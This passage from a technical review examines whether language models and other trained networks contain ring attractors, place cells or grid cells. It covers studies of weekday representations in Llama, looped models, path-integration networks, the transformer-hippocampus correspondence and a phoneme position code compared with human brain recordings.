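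Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the gaps between weekdays more closely and argue that the circle behaves like seven separate states. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B, and drew a smooth closed curve through its average activations for the seven days. They then moved a weekday token's layer 2 activation along this curve in equal steps. The later layers responded in jumps, changing little for steps close to a weekday and a lot for steps between two weekdays.

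Making the change in layer 28, close to the output, produced a much smoother response. This probably explains Goodfire's result, which also came from a late layer. At that depth, few layers remain to amplify some differences and suppress others.

They also measured how sensitive the later layers are to small changes in many directions, at points on, inside and outside the curve. The sensitivity was lowest along seven lines that run outwards from the centre through the weekdays.

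They tested whether the gaps represent the time of day by using sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different times. The time shifted the representation in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of a similar size. Almost all the variation with time was in directions outside the plane of the circle.

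They then had the model predict an hour after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along the direction that separates early from late, which lies outside the plane, made the predicted hour about 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

As sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" became less certain about the day, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. When the two days were equally likely, the activation's average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when one day was certain.

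A ring attractor removes differences in distance from the centre and keeps differences in angle. In Llama, by contrast, the distance from the centre varies with how certain the sentence is, and small differences in angle near a weekday have little effect on later layers.

In ordinary text, representations of the same weekday spread into the gaps between weekdays on the circle. To see why, the researchers took web page excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the other six. The preceding text shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the scatter around each weekday fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, and the seven groups separated.

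Gupta and colleagues acknowledge some limits to their evidence. The model's tendency to predict weekday names accounts for a substantial part of the jumps, though not all of them. Low sensitivity is also an uncertain sign of a separate state, because researchers don't fully understand why small changes to some activations have little effect. Finally, weekdays are discrete. A concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might produce a more continuous curve, but Gupta and colleagues leave that for later work.

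### Attractors across the layers of a transformer

The stable states of a ring attractor are states that the network's own update leaves unchanged. If F is the update, a stable state h must satisfy F(h) = h, and the network must apply the same F again and again. An ordinary transformer applies a different update at every layer:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses each one once per token. Layer 11 may change a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged. *Chaos in reason* (2026) therefore calls the map from layer to layer non-autonomous, the mathematical term for a system whose rule changes as it runs.

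Persistence is also a poor test for a ring attractor, because the residual stream preserves whatever lies along a direction if no layer writes to it. A circle could survive through ten layers in this way, but so would any disturbance to it, as in the first row of the table of pushes. To identify a ring attractor, researchers have to show that the network removes some disturbances and keeps others.

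In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) looked for this kind of correction in Llama 3.1 8B. They treated the model's layers as steps in time, followed the residual stream vector at the last token of a text, and reduced its path to two dimensions with PCA. Using a single prompt, they then moved, or "teleported", the vector to points on a grid in this plane and observed where the following layers took it.

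The vector tended to return to its usual path after a change in layer 7, 15 or 23, but often ended up far from it after a change in the first or last layer. Fernando and Guitchounts liken the recovery to a "pseudo-attractor". They note that changes this large may not show how the model responds to smaller, more realistic ones. The plane also contains only two of the vector's 4,096 dimensions, so the vector could return to its usual place in the plane while remaining very different in the other dimensions.

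*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) also reports that a network recovers after a vector is added to its residual stream. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed runs returned towards 1, and their difference shrank exponentially along the direction of the added vector. The paper concludes that the network actively weakens disturbances.

The cosine similarity could recover without active correction, because vectors in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer. A sideways push of length 2 reduces the similarity to 0.89 if the original vector has length 4, but only to 0.999 if later layers have increased that length to 40. The shrinking difference along the original direction is better evidence of correction, although later layers might have moved part of the disturbance into other directions. Measuring the length of the whole difference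 would help distinguish this from correction.

Even if the layers do correct disturbances, they would pass only the second of the four tests, which a network with a single stable state would also pass. Neither study pushed the activations along a circle to see whether the change remained. The experiment by Gupta and colleagues comes closest to such a test. In it, small changes near a weekday had little effect on later layers, which, if anything, resembles seven attractors rather than a ring.

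Other uses of "attractor" for language models are further from the neuroscience meaning. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) conjectures that a stack of layers maps prompts about the same concept, such as the Python programming language, to nearby activations. It describes this mapping as contractive, meaning it brings different states closer together. A mapping that did this to every pair of states would also bring different angles closer together, whereas a ring attractor preserves them.

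*Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "attractor" for clusters of activations at the end of generated text. In one model, four was the most common number of clusters across 40 settings for choosing the next word. This shows that the clusters are fairly stable, but activations can form a cluster even if nothing pulls them back to it after a disturbance.

A language model reuses the same weights each time it generates a token, so a ring attractor could in principle operate from token to token instead of from layer to layer. But a transformer has little need to maintain an angle that it can recompute from earlier tokens, as Claude 3.5 Haiku largely does with its character count.

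### Looped models

Some newer language models, called looped models, apply the same block of layers many times before they produce a token, so we can ask whether a state in these models is stable in the strict sense.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops on mathematics problems. The activations soon settled in Huginn, Parcae and a converted version of Llama, but continued to drift in Ouro.

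When a looped model settles, each layer in the repeated block has its own fixed point, so the activations follow the same closed path in every loop. This path can resemble a ring in a PCA plot. But the activations move along it from layer to layer, whereas the activity in a ring attractor stays in place when there is no turning signal.

The three models that settle all receive the original input again in every loop. In experiments with untrained models, Blayney and colleagues found that every design was unstable without this repeated input. They explain part of its effect with a simplified equation:

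xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B e

Here xₜ is the state after t loops, e is the input, and A and B are matrices. The equation leaves out the nonlinear part of the block. Without the repeated input, A leaves the state unchanged, so a disturbance in any direction remains. With the repeated input, the disturbance shrinks in every direction if the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. The spectral radius was 0.48 in the converted Llama. A disturbance multiplied by 0.48 in each loop falls below 3% of its original size after five loops.

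A ring attractor lies between these two cases, because disturbances must shrink in every direction except along the ring, where the factor is 1. The linear part of the converted Llama doesn't have this property, but the nonlinear part, which the equation omits, could still create a ring.

Observing that a model settles doesn't show whether it has a ring attractor. A ring attractor also settles, but at different stable angles from different starting points. Blayney and colleagues measured how close each run came to its own final state, which doesn't test whether different starting points lead to different stable angles.

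In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) build Attractor Models. One part of the network makes a first guess at the output, and a second part repeatedly refines that guess until it reaches a fixed point. The second part receives the first guess again at every step, because otherwise it could settle at a fixed point unrelated to the guess. A ring attractor would hold the information without this repeated input.

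No study seems to have reported a ring attractor in a language model and run the four tests on it. *EVAF* (2026) uses related terms, citing ring-shaped and spherical attractors as background for a memory module added to a language model. The designers made the method project the module's vectors back onto a sphere at every step, and a push off the sphere would disappear only because of this rule.

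Huginn would be a good model for a test because it starts each computation from a random state. An experimenter could give it the same question about weekdays many times and compare where the state settles. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that different tokens settle after different numbers of loops, so each run would have to be long enough for all of them to settle. If every run ends at the same point, the question alone determines the state. If the runs end at different points around a circle, the experimenter could push the state off the circle and, separately, along it, to see which change lasts.

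The test without input would be harder to interpret, because Huginn normally receives the question again in every loop and was never trained with it withheld partway through. If the angle disappeared, the model might have no ring attractor, or the unfamiliar conditions might only have disrupted it. A velocity signal would be easier to provide. The experimenter could change "two days after Monday" to "three days after Monday" partway through and check whether the state moves one day further around the circle or settles again from scratch.

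## Place-like and grid-like units in networks compared with brains

Gurnee and colleagues compared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with brain cells because their tuning curves looked similar. Neuroscientists who study navigation often make such comparisons more formally, by testing a network's units against the criteria for classifying cells in rats. They then try to work out what they can learn about the brain from a match.

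### Spatial cells in networks that recognise objects

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, applied these criteria to networks not trained to navigate. Their main example was VGG-16, a convolutional network that names the objects in photographs. They built a virtual laboratory where a simulated animal could stand at 289 points (17 by 17) in a square area and look in 24 directions, 15° apart, from each point. They ran each of the 6,936 views through the network separately, so it had no record of earlier views and no information about the animal's movements.

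They then measured how each unit's activation varied with position and direction.

| Cell type | What Luo and colleagues measured |
|---|---|
| Place cell | Fields of activity that cover at least 10 pixels of the unit's map and at most half the area |
| Head-direction cell | How strongly the unit prefers one direction, from the average of 24 arrows weighted by its activity |
| Border cell | A border score above 0.5, which compares activity near one wall with activity in the centre |

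Some of these criteria are easy to meet. A unit that is active over 40% of the floor still has a valid place field. If the border score is the difference between a unit's average activity near one wall and in the centre, divided by the sum of the two, the unit passes when it is more than three times as active near the wall as in the centre.

Many units in both early and late layers of VGG-16 met the criteria. Most had mixed selectivity, and a large share responded to both place and direction. Untrained networks with random weights also contained such units.

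To see how much spatial information the networks held, Luo and colleagues trained linear decoders on the views from 30% of the points and tested them on the rest. They measured errors as a fraction of the area's side, so 0.05 is 5% of its width. Always guessing the centre would give an average position error of about 0.4. The errors for position, heading and distance to the nearest wall were far below guessing level in both trained and untrained networks.

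The researchers then removed the units that scored highest for a cell type and retrained the decoders on the rest. This made little difference to decoding, even when they removed a large proportion of the units, and removing the same number of random units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights impaired decoding more, but the remaining units still carried some spatial information.

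Nearby viewpoints produce similar images, which probably explains most of this. A unit with random weights responds similarly to similar images, so its activation changes gradually as the animal moves, and some units will happen to have a single peak. The setup also helps the decoder, because the second-to-last layer of VGG-16 has 4,096 units while the training set had only about 2,100 views, and most test points were close to a training point.

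The exclusion test shows that the information is redundant, but it doesn't show what the network uses, because a retrained decoder can switch to other units and naming objects may not require the viewer's position. Removing the character count from Haiku was a stronger test, because the later layers were unchanged and could not switch to other units.

### The objections of the reviewers

The journal eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* together with its reviews. In its assessment, eLife called the findings "important" but the direct evidence for the conclusion "incomplete". Two of the three reviewers thought that the paper's claims about brains were too strong.

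Several types of spatial cell in rodents keep responding in the dark, although the clearest of O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's eight cells stopped when the lights went off. In the dark, a network whose only input is images should lose all of its spatial units.

Another reviewer described experiments that would distinguish the network's units from real cells. When an experimenter moves a prominent landmark, the preferred directions of a rat's head-direction cells all rotate together, including those of cells that fire when the rat faces away from the landmark. Units that each respond to their own part of the scene would not shift together. Many border cells in the brain also fire near a wall whichever way the animal faces, while the network's border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle. Place units that responded regardless of direction were a small minority in the network.

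The same reviewer accepted the networks as a null hypothesis, a baseline that real effects have to beat. But Luo and colleagues had not compared recordings from real cells with that baseline, and they would have to show that the recordings are no better than it before concluding that cell types are superfluous in the brain. The case for the role of spatial cells also rests on experiments that manipulated the cells directly.

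The reviewer also questioned whether the names imply the claim that Luo and colleagues criticize. The term "place cell" describes where a cell fires. Neuroscientists who use it still disagree about what makes the cells fire there and whether they serve navigation, memory or both.

Luo and colleagues replied that the reviewers had misunderstood their purpose. They meant the study as a "cautionary tale" about announcing new cell types without testing simpler explanations, and did not propose VGG-16 as a model of the brain. They planned to blur the images to resemble a rodent's vision and to vary the surroundings.

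The reply is reasonable, but it concedes much of the claim in the paper's title. The study is good evidence that a unit can pass the usual criteria in a system that doesn't track position for any purpose, but weak evidence about what place cells do in a rat. Researchers could use the same baseline for character counts by plotting tuning curves in an open language model with random weights.

### Grid cells

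Luo and colleagues did not look for grid cells. These cells, found in the medial entorhinal cortex, fire at locations that form a triangular lattice across the whole floor of an animal's enclosure. Such a regular pattern seems less likely than a single place field to appear by accident, so it would be more informative if a network developed it on its own.

Grid cells come in groups called modules, and all the cells in a module share the same spacing and orientation. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. A single module can't specify a unique position because its pattern repeats, but combining modules makes the repeats less frequent. If one module repeats every 30 cm along a track and another every 42 cm, together they repeat only every 210 cm. Llama 3.1 8B represents numbers in a similar way, with several circles of different periods.

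In 2018, Cueva and Wei, and separately Banino and colleagues, reported grid-like units in recurrent networks trained on path integration. Such a network receives an animal's starting point and its velocity at each step, and learns to output the animal's position. The reports suggested that the brain has grid cells because they are a good solution to path integration, which training or evolution will tend to find.

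Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures and settings. The simulated animal moved around a 2.2 by 2.2 metre square, and a network passed if its average error was below 10 cm. Most networks passed, but few had any grid-like units. The standard for grid cells was generous, since a network needed only one unit with a high enough grid score. This score measures how well a unit's map matches itself when rotated by 60°, and some units scored well without having a repeating pattern. The researchers also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

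The result depended heavily on the readout target, the form in which the network had to report the position.

| Readout target | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Two coordinates (Cartesian) | None |
| Distance and angle (polar) | None |
| Many output units, each with a Gaussian bump | None |
| Bumps with an inhibitory surround, equal heights | None |
| Bumps with an inhibitory surround, tuned heights | Rare |
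| Difference of softmaxes | Yes, for suitable settings |

Whether grid-like units appeared also depended on details that earlier papers had not stressed. For example, the grid-like units in Banino and colleagues' design disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues left out dropout, a training method that silences random units.

### How the target can determine the grid

A target with an inhibitory surround, also called a difference of Gaussians, has the form

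r(d) = a · exp(−d² / 2s²) − b · exp(−d² / 2w²)

Here d is the distance from the output unit's preferred place, s is the width of the central bump, and w is the larger width of the surround. The heights are a and b. Several earlier papers reported setting both heights to 1. With those values, r is zero at the centre and negative everywhere else, so the target has no bump.

The code for those papers used a difference of softmaxes instead. The softmax scales the bump and the surround so that each sums to one over all the output units, and their difference therefore sums to zero. If the surround is twice as wide as the bump, b has to be about a quarter of a. The target is then positive up to about 1.9s from the centre and negative beyond.

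Such a function responds most strongly to one wavelength. Very long waves cancel because the bump and the surround lie on the same part of the wave, and very short waves average out within the bump and within the surround. When the surround is twice as wide as the bump, the strongest response is at a wavelength of about 6.5s, or 78 cm for a bump of 12 cm. Overlapping waves of this length in three directions, 60° apart, form a triangular lattice. A plain Gaussian bump responds most strongly to the longest waves, so it does not select a repeating pattern.

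This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that the grid spacing grew with the width of the target, so the researcher's choice of width largely determined the spacing. Almost every network also had only one module. They add that real place cells have no inhibitory surround and that their fields vary in size and number.

In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete says that relaxing any of the requirements on the readout makes a network much less able to produce grid cells, though it usually still solves the task.

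### The reply

*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, gives the most detailed theory of these networks. It explains the lattices with the mathematics of pattern formation, which also describes how regular spots and stripes arise in physical systems. The theory gives conditions for hexagonal grids, including that firing rates can't be negative. The trained networks also fitted recordings from real neurons much better than hand-designed models did.

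Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reply to the criticism in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They dispute that grid cells are fragile and argue that the simulations have to be judged against this earlier theory. This seems fair for many of the 11,000 networks. If a network with Cartesian targets lacks a condition that the theory requires, its failure to form a grid isn't evidence against the theory.

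But Schaeffer and colleagues had also tested targets for which the theory predicts grids. Most of those networks scored no higher for grids than smoothed random noise. In a denser search of the same region, only one of 1,086 runs exceeded the scores of the best earlier design, and two runs that differed from that one only in their random starting point did not. On a poster about the study, Schaeffer and colleagues call the theory "suggestive, not exact or comprehensive". In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues repeat that grid-like tuning almost never appears unless researchers insert it separately.

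Both sides' results imply that path integration alone is not enough to produce grid-like units. The two sides disagree more about how narrow the additional conditions are and whether a brain would meet them.

According to the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), some later networks form hexagonal grids when trained only to encode position efficiently, but the grids of different units point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a real grid-cell module.

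A good grid pattern does not show which mechanism produces it. In hand-built models, some cells respond to both a position on the grid and a direction of movement, and they shift activity towards their neighbours in that direction. This extends to two dimensions the method that moves the bump in a ring attractor. The review reports that no one has yet found this mechanism in a trained network. Sorscher and colleagues argue that their trained networks generalise the published path-integration models, so researchers still need to establish how similar the two are.

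Grid-like patterns may not require a spatial task. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found them in feedforward networks trained on tasks unrelated to space, and took this as evidence that grids are a generally effective code. But Sorscher and colleagues had found that the hexagonal patterns in Banino and colleagues' network were indistinguishable from smoothed noise. Without a comparison with such noise, grid-like patterns in other networks could also be due to chance.

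### A transformer that matches a model of the hippocampus

*Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) relies less on matching responses. It compares the equations of a transformer with those of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM), a model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex that Whittington, Behrens and others published in 2020.

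Both systems learn to predict what they will encounter next in a simulated environment. For example, an animal might see a cat, walk north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and then west. It has never walked west from the pig, but it should expect the cat, because the four moves lead back to the start. Training covers many environments with the same layout but different objects, so each system has to learn rules that hold in all of them.

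TEM keeps track of its location with a vector g, which it updates after each action by path integration:

gₜ₊₁ = f(gₜ Wₐ)

Wₐ is a learned matrix for the action a, and f is a nonlinear function. TEM combines this location with a vector x for the object there, by multiplying every entry of g by every entry of x. The result is a memory vector p for that moment. It then stores all the memories in one matrix of connections:

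M = Σ pᵢᵀ pᵢ

where the sum runs over the earlier moments i. To recall something, TEM multiplies a query q by M. Ignoring the nonlinear function and taking only one step of recall, this gives

qM = Σ (q · pᵢ) pᵢ

TEM retrieves a sum of its memories, each weighted by its similarity to the query. An attention head does nearly the same thing when it compares a query with keys.

The correspondence becomes closer when the query contains only the current location gₜ. The product q · pᵢ then equals gₜ · gᵢ multiplied by the sum of the entries of xᵢ. If such scaling factors are the same for every memory, which Whittington and colleagues expect training to ensure, TEM's recall of the object and the transformer's can be written as

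TEM: x̂ = α Σ (gₜ · gᵢ) xᵢ

Transformer: x̂ = Σ softmax(gₜ · gᵢ / √n) xᵢ

where α is a constant and n is the number of entries in the location vector. The main difference left is the softmax, which turns the similarities into shares that add up to 100%.

An ordinary transformer needs some changes to fit this form. Its queries and keys must use the same weights and come only from the position encoding, the vector that represents each item's position in a sequence. The values, which the head copies, must come only from the objects, and the model must attend only to earlier moments. The position encoding must also change with each action, as g does in TEM.

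Here is the example of the four objects with made-up similarities, after the animal has walked west from the pig.

| Object in memory | Similarity to the current location | Share without softmax | Share with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 67% | 89% |
| Dog | 1 | 17% | 4% |
| Frog | 0 | 0% | 2% |
| Pig | 1 | 17% | 4% |

Both versions recall mostly the cat, but the softmax makes the recall sharper.

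### Place-like memory units and remapping

Whittington and colleagues trained the modified transformer on this task. Some entries of its position encoding developed maps like those of grid cells, and others developed maps like those of band cells, which fire in parallel stripes. The network had to predict objects and had no place-cell targets, so the objection about inhibitory surrounds does not apply to it directly. But the published maps are smoothed, so comparing them with smoothed noise would be useful here too.

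The place-like units come from Krotov and Hopfield's proposal for implementing attention with neurons. One group of neurons holds the query. A second group has one neuron for each memory, whose activity is that memory's softmax weight. In the example above, the neuron for the cat has an activity of 0.89 when the animal is back at the cat and much less at the other three places, so it has a place field.

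These units also remap. Remapping is a change in place cells' firing fields when an animal enters a different environment. Cells whose fields are close together in one environment often have fields far apart in another. In the transformer, each environment has its own memories, so a unit's field in one environment doesn't predict its field in another. The grid-like units in the position encoding can keep their relationships to one another because the rules of movement are the same in every environment.

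Whittington and colleagues say that this random remapping "cannot be the full picture", because place cells in the brain tend to shift their firing to places that fit the firing of particular grid cells. They suggest that the hippocampus could contain both memory neurons, which remap randomly, and neurons that hold the location query, which keep their relationship to grid cells. A recording from many place cells would then show a weak overall tendency to keep that relationship. Experimenters would still have to test this proposal.

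### Why shared equations are stronger evidence

A place field in VGG-16 shows only that a unit's response varies with position. The transformer's memory units respond at a place because the current location code matches a stored one, and TEM recalls its memories for the same reason. The two models therefore respond alike because they share a mechanism, which comes close to meeting Hesse's condition for arguments from analogy.

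Shared equations also let researchers apply findings about networks to brains. In TEM, combining 100 location cells with 100 object cells takes 10,000 memory cells, one for each pair. Adding 100 cells from a third brain region would raise the total to a million. In the transformer version, the third region adds only 100 neurons to the query, because one memory neuron can link all three regions. This may explain how the hippocampus links information from several regions without an enormous number of cells, although the transformer version needs a new memory neuron for every memory.

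The modified transformer also learned faster than TEM, although Whittington and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair because they had not optimised TEM's code.

But the correspondence is between a transformer and TEM, which is a model of the hippocampus. If TEM is wrong about the brain, the transformer's similarity to it is little evidence about real place cells. Whittington and colleagues base their claim on the mathematical relationship to carefully formulated models, and do not infer a close relationship between brains and transformers from similar responses alone.

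The result also doesn't automatically extend to language models. Their position encodings usually depend only on token order, and their queries and keys can use any information in the residual stream. Haiku, for example, mostly counts the characters again at each token instead of using path integration.

### A position code from a network in human recordings

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (October 2026), Momeni, Fried and colleagues started from a code in a network and looked for it in the brain. They studied phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. The words "gum" and "mug" contain the same three phonemes, so a listener has to represent the order of the phonemes as well as which ones occur.

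Their network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words. It reads one phoneme at a time into a single state z, and a second part of the network then produces the word from that state. To isolate the contribution of the phoneme at position i, the researchers subtracted the previous state:

Δzᵢ = zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁

In 2024, Csordás and colleagues proposed the onion hypothesis, in which the direction of an item's contribution encodes its identity and the length encodes its position, with earlier items having greater lengths. This code is very different from that of place cells because no unit has a preferred position.

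In the LSTM, a phoneme's contribution was shorter at later positions, but its direction also changed, and its contributions at distant positions were almost perpendicular. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral, in which the contribution shrinks and rotates by a fixed angle with each position. The rotation would help distinguish positions late in a word. If each contribution is 60% as long as the one before, the first two have lengths of 1 and 0.6, while the fourth and fifth have lengths of 0.22 and 0.13. The fourth and fifth are hard to tell apart by length, but the rotation separates them by the same angle as any other pair of neighbours.

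The drift in direction could also have come from the surrounding phonemes, so the researchers tested whether the network uses the rotation. They edited the state to replace one phoneme, for example turning "ant" into "ast", and checked whether the network produced the new sequence exactly.

| Method of editing | Result is a made-up word | Result is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 72% | 93% |
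| Onion | 63% | 90% |
| Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring positions | 17% | 23% |

The spiral did best, even with fewer adjustable parameters than the onion. As expected, its advantage was mostly at later positions. The edit used only the position and the two phonemes involved, so the surrounding phonemes can't explain the benefit. For made-up words, adding the rotation to a code that only shrinks raised accuracy from 64% to 72%. But adding it to the original onion formula, which also has a term that can grow with position, lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%.

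For the brain data, Momeni and colleagues used recordings from 20 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. The patients listened to 152 short sentences. The analysis used 59 electrodes from nine of the patients. All 59 were in the superior temporal gyrus, a part of the auditory cortex that responds to speech. The researchers averaged the activity during each phoneme and subtracted the activity during the previous one, as they had done with the network's states.

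This change was smaller for phonemes later in the word (a rank correlation of −0.38 over 1,110 phonemes). Later phonemes are also easier to predict, and predictable sounds produce weaker responses, so the researchers repeated the analysis within four groups of similar predictability. The decrease appeared in all four, except at the fourth position in the least predictable group. The direction of the change carried some information about whether a phoneme was a consonant or a vowel.

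This is the magnitude component of the network's code, but other processes could produce the same decrease. The auditory cortex may simply respond less as a word continues. Phonemes at the end of a word also tend to last longer, and averaging over a longer interval removes more noise, which would make the measured changes smaller. Momeni and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They say it shows that the information is available in this area, but not that the brain reads it out.

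They did not test the rotation in the brain, which would require more repetitions of the same phonemes at several positions than the existing recordings contain. Since the onion and the spiral both predict the decrease in magnitude, the human data can't distinguish between them. An experimenter could play made-up words in which one consonant occurs equally often at each position, with the neighbouring sounds balanced. Under the onion hypothesis, the direction of the response to that consonant should stay the same, while under the spiral hypothesis it should turn further as the consonant moves towards the end of the word.
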